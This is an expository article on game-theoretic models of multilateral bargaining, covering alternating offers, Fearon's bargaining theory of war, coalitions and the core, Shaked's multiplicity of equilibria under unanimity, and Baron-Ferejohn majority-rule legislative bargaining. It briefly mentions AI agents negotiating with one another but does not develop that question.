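# Multilateral bargaining: why agreements among many parties fail, and whether AI agents would face the same failures

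## Two-party bargaining and the terms needed for more parties

Multilateral bargaining is negotiation among three or more parties over a decision that will bind them jointly, such as how to divide a sum of money, which treaty to sign, or who enters a government. Economists and political scientists study it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually start with bargaining between two parties. The theory predicts that two parties should reach a deal if they know everything relevant about each other and can make the deal binding. Much of the research on larger groups examines how far this result still holds. Researchers now ask the same question about AI agents that negotiate with one another.

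### The gain from agreeing

Suppose an owner would rather keep her house than sell it for less than $300,000, and a buyer would pay up to $340,000. The reversion point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Here, she keeps the house and he keeps his money. The surplus is the total gain from agreement over the reversion point, which is $40,000 in this case. At a price of $310,000, the owner gains $10,000 and the buyer gains $30,000.

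An outcome is efficient when no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Walking away is inefficient here, because any price between the two limits is better for both parties. A price of $301,000 is as efficient as one of $320,000, because efficiency does not depend on fairness.

The deal must also be binding, so a court or some other enforcer must hold both parties to it. If the owner could take the money and keep the house, the buyer would not pay, however large the surplus. In *Paradigm Shift*, a survey of bargaining theories of war, Lake and Wan (2025) trace this whole line of thought to the economist Ronald Coase, who in 1960 set out conditions for efficient bargaining: a legal framework for liability, perfect information and no transaction costs.

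This argument shows only that some deals are better for both sides than no deal. The owner would like $339,000, the buyer would like $301,000, and each could refuse until the other gives in. To predict what they will do, a theorist has to specify who makes offers, in what order, and how much each side loses by waiting.

### Alternating offers

In the simplest procedure, one party makes a single offer, which the other accepts or rejects. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining, starts from this case, with a pie of size 1. Any positive amount is better for the responder than nothing, so the proposer can keep practically the whole pie. If the responder can make one counteroffer, she gains the advantage because she makes the last offer. If she loses nothing by waiting, she can reject the first offer and then take the whole pie.

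Impatience reduces the responder's advantage from being able to wait. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received a round later, so δ = 0.9 means that a pie next round is worth 0.9 of a pie now. In the two-round game, the responder can still get the whole pie by waiting, but that is worth only 0.9 to her today. The first proposer therefore offers her 0.9 and keeps 0.1, and she accepts.

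The result depends heavily on who makes the last offer, but most haggling has no fixed last round. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) drops the fixed last round from the model. Two players take turns proposing how to divide the pie until one accepts the other's proposal.

Suppose both players have the same δ, and let x be the share that a proposer keeps whenever it is his or her turn. A responder who refuses will keep x one round later, which is worth δx today. She therefore accepts δx and refuses anything less. The proposer has no reason to offer more than δx, so he keeps the rest:

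x = 1 − δx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ).

For δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and the responder gets 0.474. She gains nothing by refusing, because the 0.526 she would get as proposer in the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.526, or 0.474, now. For δ = 0.99, the first proposer's share is 0.5025. The advantage of going first approaches zero as the players become more patient or the rounds become shorter.

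The derivation assumed that x is the same in every round. Whether other strategies could lead to a different division depends on the definition of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player gain by changing strategy alone. Ray's lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* (2006) show that every division of the pie then qualifies, because each player can vow to refuse anything below a chosen share. These vows are not credible. With δ = 0.9, a player who expects 0.6 tomorrow values it at 0.54 today, so he should accept 0.55 now even if he vowed to refuse it. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such vows by requiring that no player gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

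Under that stricter standard only one division is left, and Ray's proof is short. Let M be the largest share a proposer can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest. A responder can get at most δM by refusing, so a proposer can secure 1 − δM, which means m ≥ 1 − δM. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Combining the two inequalities gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ) and m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ). The proof uses the fact that the proposer has only one person to satisfy.

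The players agree in the first round, so they lose nothing to delay. Osborne's intuition is that if two fully informed players were going to agree late, both would prefer to make the same agreement now, and they should see that.

Who gets more depends mainly on patience. With different discount factors, the first proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If the first proposer has δ₁ = 0.9 and the responder has δ₂ = 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.714. With the values swapped, he gets 0.357, so going first does little to help the less patient player. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round of delay reduces each player's payoff by a fixed amount instead of a proportion. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, he takes the entire pie. If he loses more, he keeps only the amount the other player loses per round. The players still agree immediately despite the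 lopsided division.

The reversion point affects the split when talks may collapse. Osborne replaces impatience with a small chance, after each refusal, that some outside event ends the bargaining. As that chance goes to zero, risk-neutral players (those who value a gamble at its average payoff) each get their reversion payoff plus half the surplus. In the house example, the price would be $320,000. A private alternative that a party may choose to take works differently. Suppose both sides are very patient, and the buyer can respond to any offer by taking another house that would leave him $15,000 better off. This alternative doesn't affect the price, because he already expects to gain about $20,000 from the current deal and would never use it. An alternative worth $25,000 would raise his gain to $25,000.

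The theorem that two fully informed parties settle at once applies to a particular bargaining procedure, and is a good first approximation elsewhere. Osborne points out that several equilibria appear if a player may walk out after the other side has refused an offer. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, studied parties who keep making choices that affect each other while they disagree, as when a union decides each week whether to strike. If both parties are patient enough, such a model can have many equilibria, including some in which rational, fully informed parties delay agreement. Other games of the same type still have one equilibrium, with immediate agreement.

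### Why costly fighting leaves room for a deal

War looks like a counterexample, because states fight even though both sides know beforehand that it will be expensive. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats this as a bargaining problem. Two states, A and B, dispute a good of size 1, such as territory, and x is the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p, and B wins it otherwise. Fighting also inflicts losses of c_A on A and c_B on B, measured in the same units as the good.

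If the states are risk-neutral, A expects p − c_A from war and prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − p − c_B, so it prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer every x between p − c_A and p + c_B to war, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, which is positive as long as fighting costs anything.

In his own example, two sides are dividing $100. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both sides would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because the sum to be divided is $100 with or without a war, but fighting costs the two sides $40 in total. They could write the division they expect war to produce on average into a treaty and save that $40.

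A change in military strength shifts the range but does not close it. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so the range runs from $60 to $100 for A. That is better for A, but the range is as wide as before. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

Fearon needed some assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The states must not be gamblers who prefer an even chance of all or nothing to half for certain. (If they actively dislike risk, the range gets wider.) And the disputed good must be finely divisible. Given all that, he asked why states would ever miss the range, and accepted these answers:

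- Private information, together with a reason to lie about it. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. The obvious cure would be for the two to compare what they know. But a state gets better terms by exaggerating its strength or its resolve, so its rival has reason to disbelieve what it hears.
- Commitment problems. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but no authority will hold it to the promise. Its weakening neighbour may prefer to fight now.
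- Indivisible stakes. Fearon found this answer logically sound and less convincing in practice, since states can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He grants that conventions at home can rule such devices out. Nobody proposed that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War should reign in alternate years.

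Lake and Wan report that in widely used textbooks, this view of war has replaced the older one, in which the desire for gain was enough to explain war. They see the main challenge to it as coming from scholars who doubt that leaders decide rationally. None of Fearon's answers depends on the number of states involved. Two states with full information, enforceable treaties and divisible stakes would have no reason to fight. If three states under the same conditions could still fail to agree, there would have to be another cause.

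### What a third party adds

When only two parties are bargaining, a party that rejects a deal can only fall back on the reversion point, but when there are three, two of them can leave and make their own deal without the third. A coalition is any subset of the parties that can act together, and the grand coalition is all of them. The characteristic function v(S) is the total that coalition S can secure without the others.

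Suppose firms A, B and C can each earn $10 million a year alone. If they pool their warehouses, A and B can earn $50 million together, A and C $40 million, B and C $30 million, and all three $90 million. The reversion point is $10 million for each firm, so the surplus from a three-way agreement is $60 million. Someone proposes giving A $20 million, B $25 million and C $45 million. Each firm would get more than its reversion point, which would be enough in a two-party problem, but here A and B could do better by leaving C out. They would get $45 million together under the proposal, and could instead earn $50 million and split it, say, 22 and 28. Equal shares of $30 million would hold, because every pair would then get $60 million, more than any pair can earn by itself.

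The core is the set of divisions that give no coalition such a reason to leave, and in some problems it is empty. A division in the core has to satisfy every coalition smaller than the whole group, so the number of conditions grows quickly with the number of parties, from 2 for two parties to 6 for three and 1,022 for ten.

With more than two parties, the decision rule also matters. It sets how many parties must consent for a proposal to bind everyone, from a simple majority to all of them. With two parties, majority rule and unanimity are the same, since a majority of two is two. With three, majority rule lets two parties bind the third against its will, while unanimity gives each party a veto. The rules must also specify who proposes after a refusal. Two parties can take turns, but with three, the next proposer could be the first party to refuse or one drawn by lot.

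### Five meanings of failure

Writers who claim that bargaining among many parties fails may mean quite different things by "fails", and evidence of one kind of failure is often not evidence of another.

The simplest failure is breakdown, in which the parties end at the reversion point although they could all have done better. Each of the three firms would then earn 10, and together they would lose the whole surplus of 60.

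Delay wastes part of the surplus. If δ = 0.9 and the firms settle only after refusing three rounds of offers, the 60 they gain is worth 0.9³ × 60, or about 44, when talks begin.

An agreement can harm an excluded party without wasting anything. Under majority rule, A and B could combine all three firms' operations, take 45 each and leave C with nothing. Total earnings would still be 90, so the outcome is efficient by the definition above, but C would have been better off with no agreement. In other cases a deal hurts a party that never signed it, which economists call an externality. Two-party deals can also harm outsiders, as a price-fixing cartel does, but neither party can push the other below the reversion point, because each can refuse.

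Instability means that for every possible division, some coalition can do better by leaving. If A and B agree on a division, C can draw B away with a better offer, A can then make C a better offer, and each new division can be upset in the same way. Instability does not determine what the parties will do. They may keep changing coalitions, give up, or sign whatever proposal is current when a deadline arrives.

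Osborne notes that when more than two players must all consent, every possible agreement is the immediate result of some subgame perfect equilibrium. The theory therefore does not predict which agreement they will reach. This indeterminacy does not hurt players who all expect the same division, but they lose if each expects a different one and holds out for it. The theorem alone does not determine how often that happens.

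## Why unanimous bargaining among three or more has no single predicted outcome

The alternating-offers game can be extended to more than two parties. They take turns, in a fixed order, proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. After each proposal the others respond one by one, and the proposal binds only if all of them accept. If anyone refuses, the pie shrinks to δ times its previous value and the next party makes a proposal. Everyone knows the rules, the discount factor δ and the whole history of offers and refusals. With two parties this game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, but with three or more who are patient enough, every possible division is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium, even a division that gives one party everything.

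Economists usually credit this result to Avner Shaked, who never published it. Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, says the first proof, for three parties with δ above 1/2, appeared in Herrero's 1985 doctoral thesis. He cites an article by Sutton and a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein for the attribution to Shaked.

The result depends on the talks having no fixed end. Rubinstein (2004), in *Problem Set 9 (Extensive Games III)*, asks students to show that when three parties have a single round, the only outcome is that the proposer takes the whole pie, as with two parties. With two rounds, the first proposer keeps 1 − δ, offers δ to the party who would propose next, and leaves the third with nothing. Reasoning backward from the last round gives a single division for any known number of rounds.

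### How expectations can hold a proposer to any division

In one example, parties A, B and C propose in that order and have δ = 0.9. They all expect a division that gives A and B 0.1 each and C 0.8. A proposes first and everyone has a veto, so it is not obvious why A would propose this division instead of, say, equal thirds. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, writes out the strategies that Shaked used.

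Each proposer offers the expected division, and the others accept it. A responder gains nothing by refusing, because the next proposer will offer the same division a round later, when it is worth less. For example, C's share of 0.8 would then be worth only 0.72 to her.

If a proposer asks for more than his expected share, everyone's expectations change before the others answer. They now expect the whole pie to go in the next round to the first responder, in alphabetical order, who was offered less than half. At least one responder always qualifies, because two responders cannot each get half if the proposer keeps anything. That responder refuses, since the whole pie next round is worth 0.9 to her today and she was offered less than 0.5. The next proposer then gives her everything, and the party who asked for too much gets nothing.

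So if A proposes equal thirds, B refuses her third and gets the whole pie a round later. A gets nothing, when he could have had 0.1. If he instead tries to win B over by offering her 0.7 and keeping 0.2, C is left with 0.1 and refuses, because C now expects the whole pie.

The others also need a reason to go along with the reward. Suppose it is B's turn to propose and everyone expects C to get everything. If B asks for a share, everyone will instead expect everything to go to a responder who would get less than half under B's proposal, so B still gets nothing. If A refuses his share of zero, he faces the same offer in the next round. Neither gains by deviating, so the outcome meets the requirement of subgame perfection, but neither loses by it, so a slightly stubborn party might deviate anyway.

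This is possible because there is more than one responder. Suppose two parties with δ = 0.9 expect a division that gives the proposer nothing. He can offer the responder 0.92 and keep 0.08. She accepts, because even the whole pie next round is worth only 0.9 to her. With two responders, he would have to give each of them at least 0.9 to be sure of their consent, which adds up to more than the whole pie.

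For n parties, a proposer who keeps anything leaves less than 1 for the other n − 1, so at least one of them gets less than 1/(n − 1). She refuses in return for the whole pie next round as long as

δ ≥ 1/(n − 1).

This threshold is 1/2 for three parties, 1/3 for four and 1/9 for ten. With ten parties, the construction works even if each round of delay destroys more than four-fifths of the pie's value. For two parties the threshold would be 1, which no impatient party reaches. Ray derives essentially the same condition for a version in which the first party to refuse makes the next proposal, so the result does not depend on a fixed order of proposers.

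Even this much patience is unnecessary if the responders vote simultaneously. Carvalho attributes this version to Haller (1986). Both responders vote against any proposal other than the expected one. Each expects the other to vote no, so neither can change the result by changing her own vote. A responder with δ = 0.1 would vote against an offer of 0.9. This is a weaker argument than Shaked's because both responders may want the offer they reject to pass, whereas in Shaked's the responder who refuses gains a lot by doing so.

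### Delay and permanent disagreement

Ray notes that the same punishments can support inefficient outcomes. Suppose A, B and C expect to settle on equal thirds, but only in the fourth round. In each of the first three rounds, the proposer asks for the whole pie and the others refuse. Each party then gets a third of 0.9³, or 0.243, instead of the 0.333 from an immediate settlement. If A proposes equal thirds at the start, everyone treats this as a deviation, so B expects the whole pie next round and refuses. Osborne's intuition for two parties was that both would see the benefit of making the later agreement now. All three parties can see that benefit here, but none has a reason to propose the early agreement, because the first to do so gets nothing.

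Carvalho found that earlier authors had mentioned such delays without proving that they could occur. For the game with simultaneous votes, he constructed equilibria in which the parties settle at any chosen round, and another in which they never settle. In that one, every proposer asks for the whole pie, and every responder votes against any offer that gives her less than all of it. A responder who softened her demand would change nothing, because the other responder would still vote no.

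### The stationary division

All these equilibria depend on memory, because the parties have to know who asked for too much. In a stationary equilibrium they ignore past behavior, so they cannot reward or punish it. If the order of proposers is also fixed, only one division is possible.

Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. The next party in the order will be the proposer if she refuses, so she accepts δx. The party after her would then be next in line and get δx one round later, so she accepts δ²x today. The three shares must add up to one:

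x + δx + δ²x = 1, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ + δ²).

For δ = 0.9, the shares are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. Okbay reproduces Herrero's proof that no other stationary equilibrium exists, for any number of parties. Ray works out the stationary shares under two other rules for choosing the next proposer. With δ = 0.9, the three rules give:

| Who proposes after a refusal | First proposer | Second party | Third party |
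|---|---|---|---|
| The next party in the order | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.299 |
| The first party to refuse | 0.357 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Any of the three, by lot | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

A responder who is certain to propose next if she refuses has more to gain by refusing than one whose chance to propose depends on a lottery, so the proposer must offer her more.

Cardona and Ponsatí (2006), in *Bargaining one-dimensional social choices*, explain why stationarity and impatience together leave only one outcome when the parties are dividing shares. The proposer offers each responder exactly what refusing is worth to her. That value depends on what she would get as proposer, and so on what she would have to offer the others. Since the shares add up to one, these conditions have a single solution. The argument fails when the parties choose one policy for everybody, such as where along a road to build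 a hospital, because the proposer cannot tailor the offer to each responder. Cardona and Ponsatí still find a unique stationary outcome in many such problems, but only with extra conditions on the parties' preferences.

The parties in these games also agree without delay. *Bargaining with many players* (Kultti and Vartiainen, 2008) explains why for the version in which the first party to refuse proposes next. If the parties were going to settle later, the current proposer could offer the same settlement now, and the responders would accept it because their answers depend only on the offer.

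As δ approaches 1, the shares under all three rules approach equal thirds. This is also the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the reversion point. John Nash derived it in 1950 for two parties from general requirements, such as efficiency and equal treatment of parties in identical positions, without specifying who makes offers. In *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space*, Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) proved that when parties bargain over more than one pie, all stationary equilibria still approach the Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks, provided the boundary of the possible payoffs is smooth. Roughly, smoothness means that a small sacrifice by one party can benefit the others in any proportion.

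Kultti and Vartiainen's counterexample has a kink in that boundary. Parties 1 and 2 divide a pie, while party 3 gets a payoff of 1 from any efficient agreement, however they divide it. The Nash solution gives parties 1 and 2 half each. In the stationary equilibrium that Kultti and Vartiainen compute, party 1 gets about a third and party 2 about two thirds, however short the rounds. Party 2 has the advantage because she proposes next if she refuses party 1's offer, while party 1 has to wait through party 3's turn if he refuses hers. The order of proposers still matters in the limit because party 3 takes up a turn despite having no stake in the division.

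### Ways to restore a prediction

Okbay lists about twenty papers that change the game or the strategies to get rid of the extra equilibria. The most common approach is to assume stationarity, usually on the grounds that simple strategies are easier to learn and carry out. Okbay repeats Osborne and Rubinstein's objection that after a party has deviated many times, the others have no reason to believe it will act as if nothing had happened.

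Shaked's strategies are also simple by one standard measure, the number of states a player has to distinguish. For three parties they need four states, one for the original division and one for each party that might be due the whole pie. In 2000, Chatterjee and Sabourian tried a different measure, under which a strategy is more complex if it uses more information from earlier rounds. Kultti and Vartiainen take their result as a justification for stationarity, while Okbay says it only narrows the set of equilibria.

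Okbay tried limited memory instead. Her players can condition their actions only on the current and previous rounds, and she claims that the stationary division is then the only equilibrium. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017) contradict this in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*. They proved that, in a general class of games with the same limit on memory, sufficiently patient parties can still support immediate agreement on any proposal in equilibrium, and also endless delay. The conflict may come from a step in Okbay's proof where the other players adjust after one changes her strategy, although a test for equilibrium has to hold the others' strategies fixed. The 2017 result appeared in a refereed journal and is the better guide. On that evidence, short memory does not produce a single predicted outcome.

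Under more complicated rules, even stationarity may not be enough to give a single predicted outcome. *Delay, multiplicity, and non-existence of equilibrium in unanimity bargaining games* (Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski, 2015) studies games in which chance determines the next proposer and the order of responses, with odds that depend on the current situation and on who refused. These games may have no stationary equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which nobody randomises. If one exists, the parties may still delay agreement, and several different outcomes can remain as they become infinitely patient. One reason to expect these problems is that how bargaining continues can depend on who refuses, so what the responders could each hope to gain by refusing may add up to more than the pie.

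Another remedy lets satisfied parties leave. Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, extended the two-party game so that a responder who accepts takes her share and leaves, while those who refused continue bargaining with the proposer over the rest. Suppose δ = 0.9 and A offers B and C 0.321 each, keeping 0.357. If C accepts and B refuses, C leaves with 0.321, and A and B play the two-party game over the remaining 0.679. B proposes first, so she gets 0.679/1.9, or 0.357, which is worth 0.321 to her today, exactly what A offered. B can no longer expect the whole pie as a reward for refusing, because C has taken part of it and the two-party game has only one outcome. This gives the shares in the second row of the table without assuming that the parties ignore the past.

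This remedy works only if the parties can complete the deal piece by piece. Someone has to pay C before A and B have agreed, which is difficult if the surplus arises only once all three have signed. The parties must also know one another's terms. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, gave an example in which each responder learns only her own share, and there are again several equilibrium outcomes. They had in mind cases such as lawsuits with joint and several liability, where a plaintiff can recover the full damages from any one of the defendants and may settle with each separately.

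When the risk of collapse replaces impatience, δ is the probability that talks survive a refusal. *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) places this risk on the proposer alone, who may drop out with nothing after a refusal while the others carry on. The article compares this with the formation of Belgium's government in 2019–2020. The Flemish nationalist party N-VA had won the most votes and took the first initiative, but the other parties rejected its programme and eventually governed without it.

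This game still has many equilibria, including some in which nobody ever agrees, but a party's place in the order gives it the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. With three parties and δ = 0.9, the first proposer expects 0.316, the next in line 0.332 and the last 0.352, so proposing is now a disadvantage. Shaked's punishments fail because a responder who is offered nothing can refuse and hope that the proposer drops out.

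Under this remedy, if the parties refuse every offer, they drop out one at a time until the last one has the whole pie. Before the talks begin, each party's average payoff from this process equals what it would get from an agreement. Agreement therefore creates no surplus, so the model does not fit negotiations in which failure hurts everyone.

### From many equilibria to failed talks

Shaked's result shows that full information, enforceable agreements and credible threats, which guarantee a prompt settlement in the basic two-party game, are not enough to guarantee one among three parties. It does not imply that three parties usually fail to agree, since in many of these equilibria they agree immediately and waste nothing.

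Two-party bargaining can also lack a single predicted outcome. In another exercise from the same problem set, Rubinstein gives two parties the same fixed cost c for every round of delay. Any division that leaves the first proposer with at least c is then an equilibrium outcome. In the two-party model with choices during disagreement, *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* finds that the length of a possible delay depends on the payoffs during disagreement and not on the discount factor. With three parties, the problem appears even in the standard game, where discounting is ordinary and the parties can only wait between rounds.

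The practical danger is that the parties' expectations clash. Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 with δ = 0.9. A expects equal shares, B expects to get 60, and C expects to get 50. Under Shaked's strategies, a responder accepts nine-tenths of the share she expects, which is 30 for A, 54 for B and 45 for C. These amounts add up to 129, so no proposal can satisfy all three. If each refuses once before they revise their expectations, the present value of the 100 falls to 72.9.

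None of them has made an error in reasoning, because each follows a strategy that belongs to some equilibrium. In the two-party game, a responder who held out for 60 could find her mistake by working through the rules, but three parties cannot settle their disagreement that way. They need a shared reason to expect one particular division, such as a custom or a mediator's proposal they have all seen.

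Equal shares are an obvious prediction when the parties are patient and in identical positions, and the stationary equilibria also give roughly equal shares. But if one party contributes most of the money and another most of the members, the first can propose shares in proportion to money and the second shares in proportion to membership. Nothing in the game gives the third party a reason to prefer either principle.

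## The proposer's advantage under majority rule

Under majority rule, a proposer needs the consent of only some of the others and can choose whose votes to win, whereas under unanimity he has to satisfy everyone. The standard model of majority-rule bargaining, from *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn 1989), was designed for a legislature whose members each want money for their own districts.

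An odd number of members, n, divide a pie of size 1. Each round begins with a lottery that gives every member a 1/n chance of becoming the proposer. The proposer names a division, and the members vote on it without amending it, which is called a closed rule. (An open rule allows amendments first.) A simple majority makes the proposal binding. If the proposal fails, the pie shrinks to δ times its value and a new round begins. If no proposal ever passes, everyone gets nothing.

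### The price of a vote

In a stationary equilibrium with identical members, each member expects the same payoff v at the start of a round, before the lottery. If a proposal fails, she expects v one round later, which is worth δv today, so she votes for any proposal that gives her at least δv. This assumes that she votes as if she were pivotal, meaning that her vote decides the outcome. Without this assumption, she might vote against her own interest when her vote can't change the outcome, as in Haller's version of the unanimity game.

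The proposer has his own vote and needs (n − 1)/2 more. He picks that many members at random, offers each of them δv, and offers the rest nothing. The proposal passes at once, so the members' expected payoffs add up to the whole pie. Since they are in identical positions before the lottery, v is 1/n. A vote therefore costs δ/n, and the proposer keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

With three members and δ = 1, the proposer, A, keeps 2/3, offers B 1/3 and leaves C with nothing. If B refuses, she faces three equally likely outcomes: she proposes next and keeps 2/3, she is the chosen partner and gets 1/3, or she gets nothing. Her expected share is 1/3, so she gains nothing by refusing. A can win her vote with only 1/3 because she may be left out next time.

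With δ = 1, the formula gives these divisions:

| Members | Proposer's share | Members paid | Members left with nothing | Proposer's share relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 1, at 0.333 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 0.600 | 2, at 0.200 each | 2 | 3 times |
| 101 | 0.505 | 50, at 0.0099 each | 50 | 51 times |

As the legislature grows, the proposer's share falls towards one half, but the average share falls much faster. In a legislature of n members, the proposer gets exactly (n + 1)/2 times the average share, because he keeps his own average share and the average share of everyone he leaves out. This multiple rises with n but the proposer's payoff does not, although Squintani writes that it does in the lecture slides *Models of Elections*.

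The proposer keeps this advantage even when the parties are patient. In the three-party unanimity game with proposers chosen by lot, δ = 0.9 gave the proposer 0.4 and the other two members 0.3 each. Under majority rule, the proposer still gives one member 0.3 but keeps the other's 0.3, for a total of 0.7. As δ approaches 1, the proposer's share approaches two thirds under majority rule and one third under unanimity.

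The result also holds when the number of rounds is limited. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), a set of class notes on the article, works through a version with two rounds. The proposer in the last round takes everything, as under unanimity, so each member expects 1/n from that round and accepts δ/n in the first, the same as in the game with unlimited rounds.

Political scientists call a coalition "minimal winning" if it has no more members than it needs to win. Its members agree in the first round and divide the whole pie, without breakdown or delay. The outcome may still count as a failure by exclusion, because nearly half of the full group gets nothing from a decision that binds everyone. Unlike the excluded firm in the warehouse example, those left out are no worse off than they would be with no agreement.

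Before the lottery, every member has the same expected share. If members divide many pies and hold a new lottery each time, their totals will be roughly equal in the long run, which would not be true with a permanent agenda setter. The proposer's advantage doesn't average out in a group that makes only one large decision.

### Punishments under majority rule

These results assume that members ignore the past. If they can respond to it, majority rule has the same problem of multiple equilibria as unanimity. Baron and Ferejohn showed that with at least five members, any division can be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium if

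1 > δ > (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)).

The lower limit is 0.875 for five members, 0.75 for seven and about 0.515 for 101. The strategies Squintani sets out resemble Shaked's. A majority rejects any proposal that departs from the expected division, and the next proposer offers a division that gives the previous proposer nothing and rewards those who voted no. If she doesn't, the others punish her in the same way.

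With five members and δ = 0.9, three of the four responders have to vote no to defeat a proposal. The three with the smallest offers would get at most three quarters of the pie between them. The whole pie next round is worth 0.9 today, which is enough to reward all three for voting no. Under unanimity only one responder has to be rewarded, so the δ required falls towards zero as the group grows, whereas under majority rule it falls only to one half.

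With three members the condition would require δ to be above 1.25, so it never holds. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2018) studied that case in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining* and found that any division giving all three members something can be agreed on immediately for some value of δ. They also found equilibria with arbitrarily long delay.

These punishments also depend on memory. According to the class notes, if δ partly represents the chance of re-election, newcomers may not know whom to punish. This objection is fair for a legislature but weaker for a small group with a written record.

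### When stationary payoffs are unique

Members may differ in how often they get to propose and in how patient they are. Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved that the stationary payoffs are still unique under any decision rule short of unanimity. Eraslan also showed that a member never loses by having a higher chance of proposing if all members are equally patient, or by being more patient if all have the same chance of proposing.

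A party that proposes more often may not expect a larger share, because the others must offer it more for its vote. Suppose A, B and C propose with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and there are only two rounds, with δ = 1. In the first round, they would accept shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, since that is what each expects from the last round. A and B would therefore both seek C's vote, and C would seek B's. Nobody seeks A's vote, so A gets a share only when it proposes and keeps 0.75. It expects 0.40 × 0.75, or 0.30, while B and C each expect 0.35. With unlimited rounds, if A expected less than the others, it would accept the smallest share, so B and C would start seeking its vote. In the stationary equilibrium, all three expect one third, because B and C leave A out just often enough to cancel its advantage in proposing.

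Only the equilibrium payoffs are unique. *Veto players and equilibrium uniqueness in the Baron–Ferejohn model* (2016) formally proves that different equilibrium strategies can lead to the same payoffs. In this example, B could always choose C as a partner while C chooses A four times out of five, or B could sometimes choose A while C does so less often. The theory can therefore predict each member's expected payoff but not which coalition will form.

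*Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining* (Eraslan and McLennan, 2013) extended the uniqueness theorem to any list of winning coalitions, even one that differs from proposer to proposer. It assumes that every winning coalition divides a pie of the same size. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) lets the size of the pie depend on who is in the coalition, and shows that uniqueness can then fail with only three members.

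In his first example, any two of the three members can form a coalition, each member is equally likely to propose, and δ = 0.9. B and C together produce 1, but any coalition that includes A produces only 0.4. A proposer may also pass. If A always passes, B and C can each count on being in the eventual coalition, so neither accepts less than 3/7, or about 0.43. That is more than the 0.4 A has to share, so A is better off passing. If A always makes an offer, B and C each risk being left out when A proposes, so they accept 6/17, or about 0.35, and A gains by offering it. Both patterns are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, B and C require exactly 0.4, and A makes an offer with probability 1/3 when its turn comes.

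That example depends on A's passing, which delays agreement. Evdokimov gives another in which agreement is immediate and larger coalitions always produce more. A proposes 15 times out of 16 and always suggests the grand coalition, which produces 5. B and C can each produce 2 alone. There are three equilibria, which differ in what B and C do when they propose. If they always act alone, A requires about 2.2 to vote for a proposal. If they always suggest the grand coalition, A requires about 1.5, and if they do each half the time, about 2. Evdokimov also proves that if every equilibrium leads to immediate agreement, three members under simple majority rule have unique stationary payoffs, whatever each coalition produces.

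### What amendments change

Under an open rule, a lottery picks another member after each proposal. That member can send the proposal to a final vote or offer an amendment. If the members prefer the amendment, it replaces the proposal, a round passes, and a new lottery picks someone to respond to it. A proposer who leaves members out therefore risks having one of them picked to respond.

Squintani solves the game for three patient members. A keeps s and offers B the remaining 1 − s. If the lottery picks B, she sends the proposal to a vote and it passes. If it picks C, he proposes to keep s himself, gives B the same 1 − s, and leaves A with nothing. The proposer's expected payoff is therefore half of s plus half the discounted value of being left out. A has to offer B as much as she would get by amending, which gives

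s = (4 − δ²)/(4 + 2δ − δ²).

For δ = 0.9, A asks for 0.64 and offers B 0.36, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 under a closed rule. Because the proposal may be amended, A expects only 0.40 in total, and C expects 0.18 instead of nothing. On average, the three lose about 9% of the pie to delay.

If δ is below √3 − 1, or about 0.73, the loss from delay is too large for A to risk, so A offers shares to both B and C. With δ = 0.5, A keeps half and gives B and C a quarter each, and they accept immediately. Under a closed rule, A would keep 0.83 of the total.

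Baron and Ferejohn concluded from such results that amendments make the division more equal but cause some delay. They expected a patient proposer to pay half the other members enough to send his proposal to a vote, which would make the average delay one round. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, argue that this overlooks a cheaper strategy. A member who would amend a proposal if the lottery picked her may still vote for it once someone else has sent it to a vote, because voting it down would add another round. The proposer can therefore pay a few members generously not to amend, and buy the remaining votes he needs at the ordinary price.

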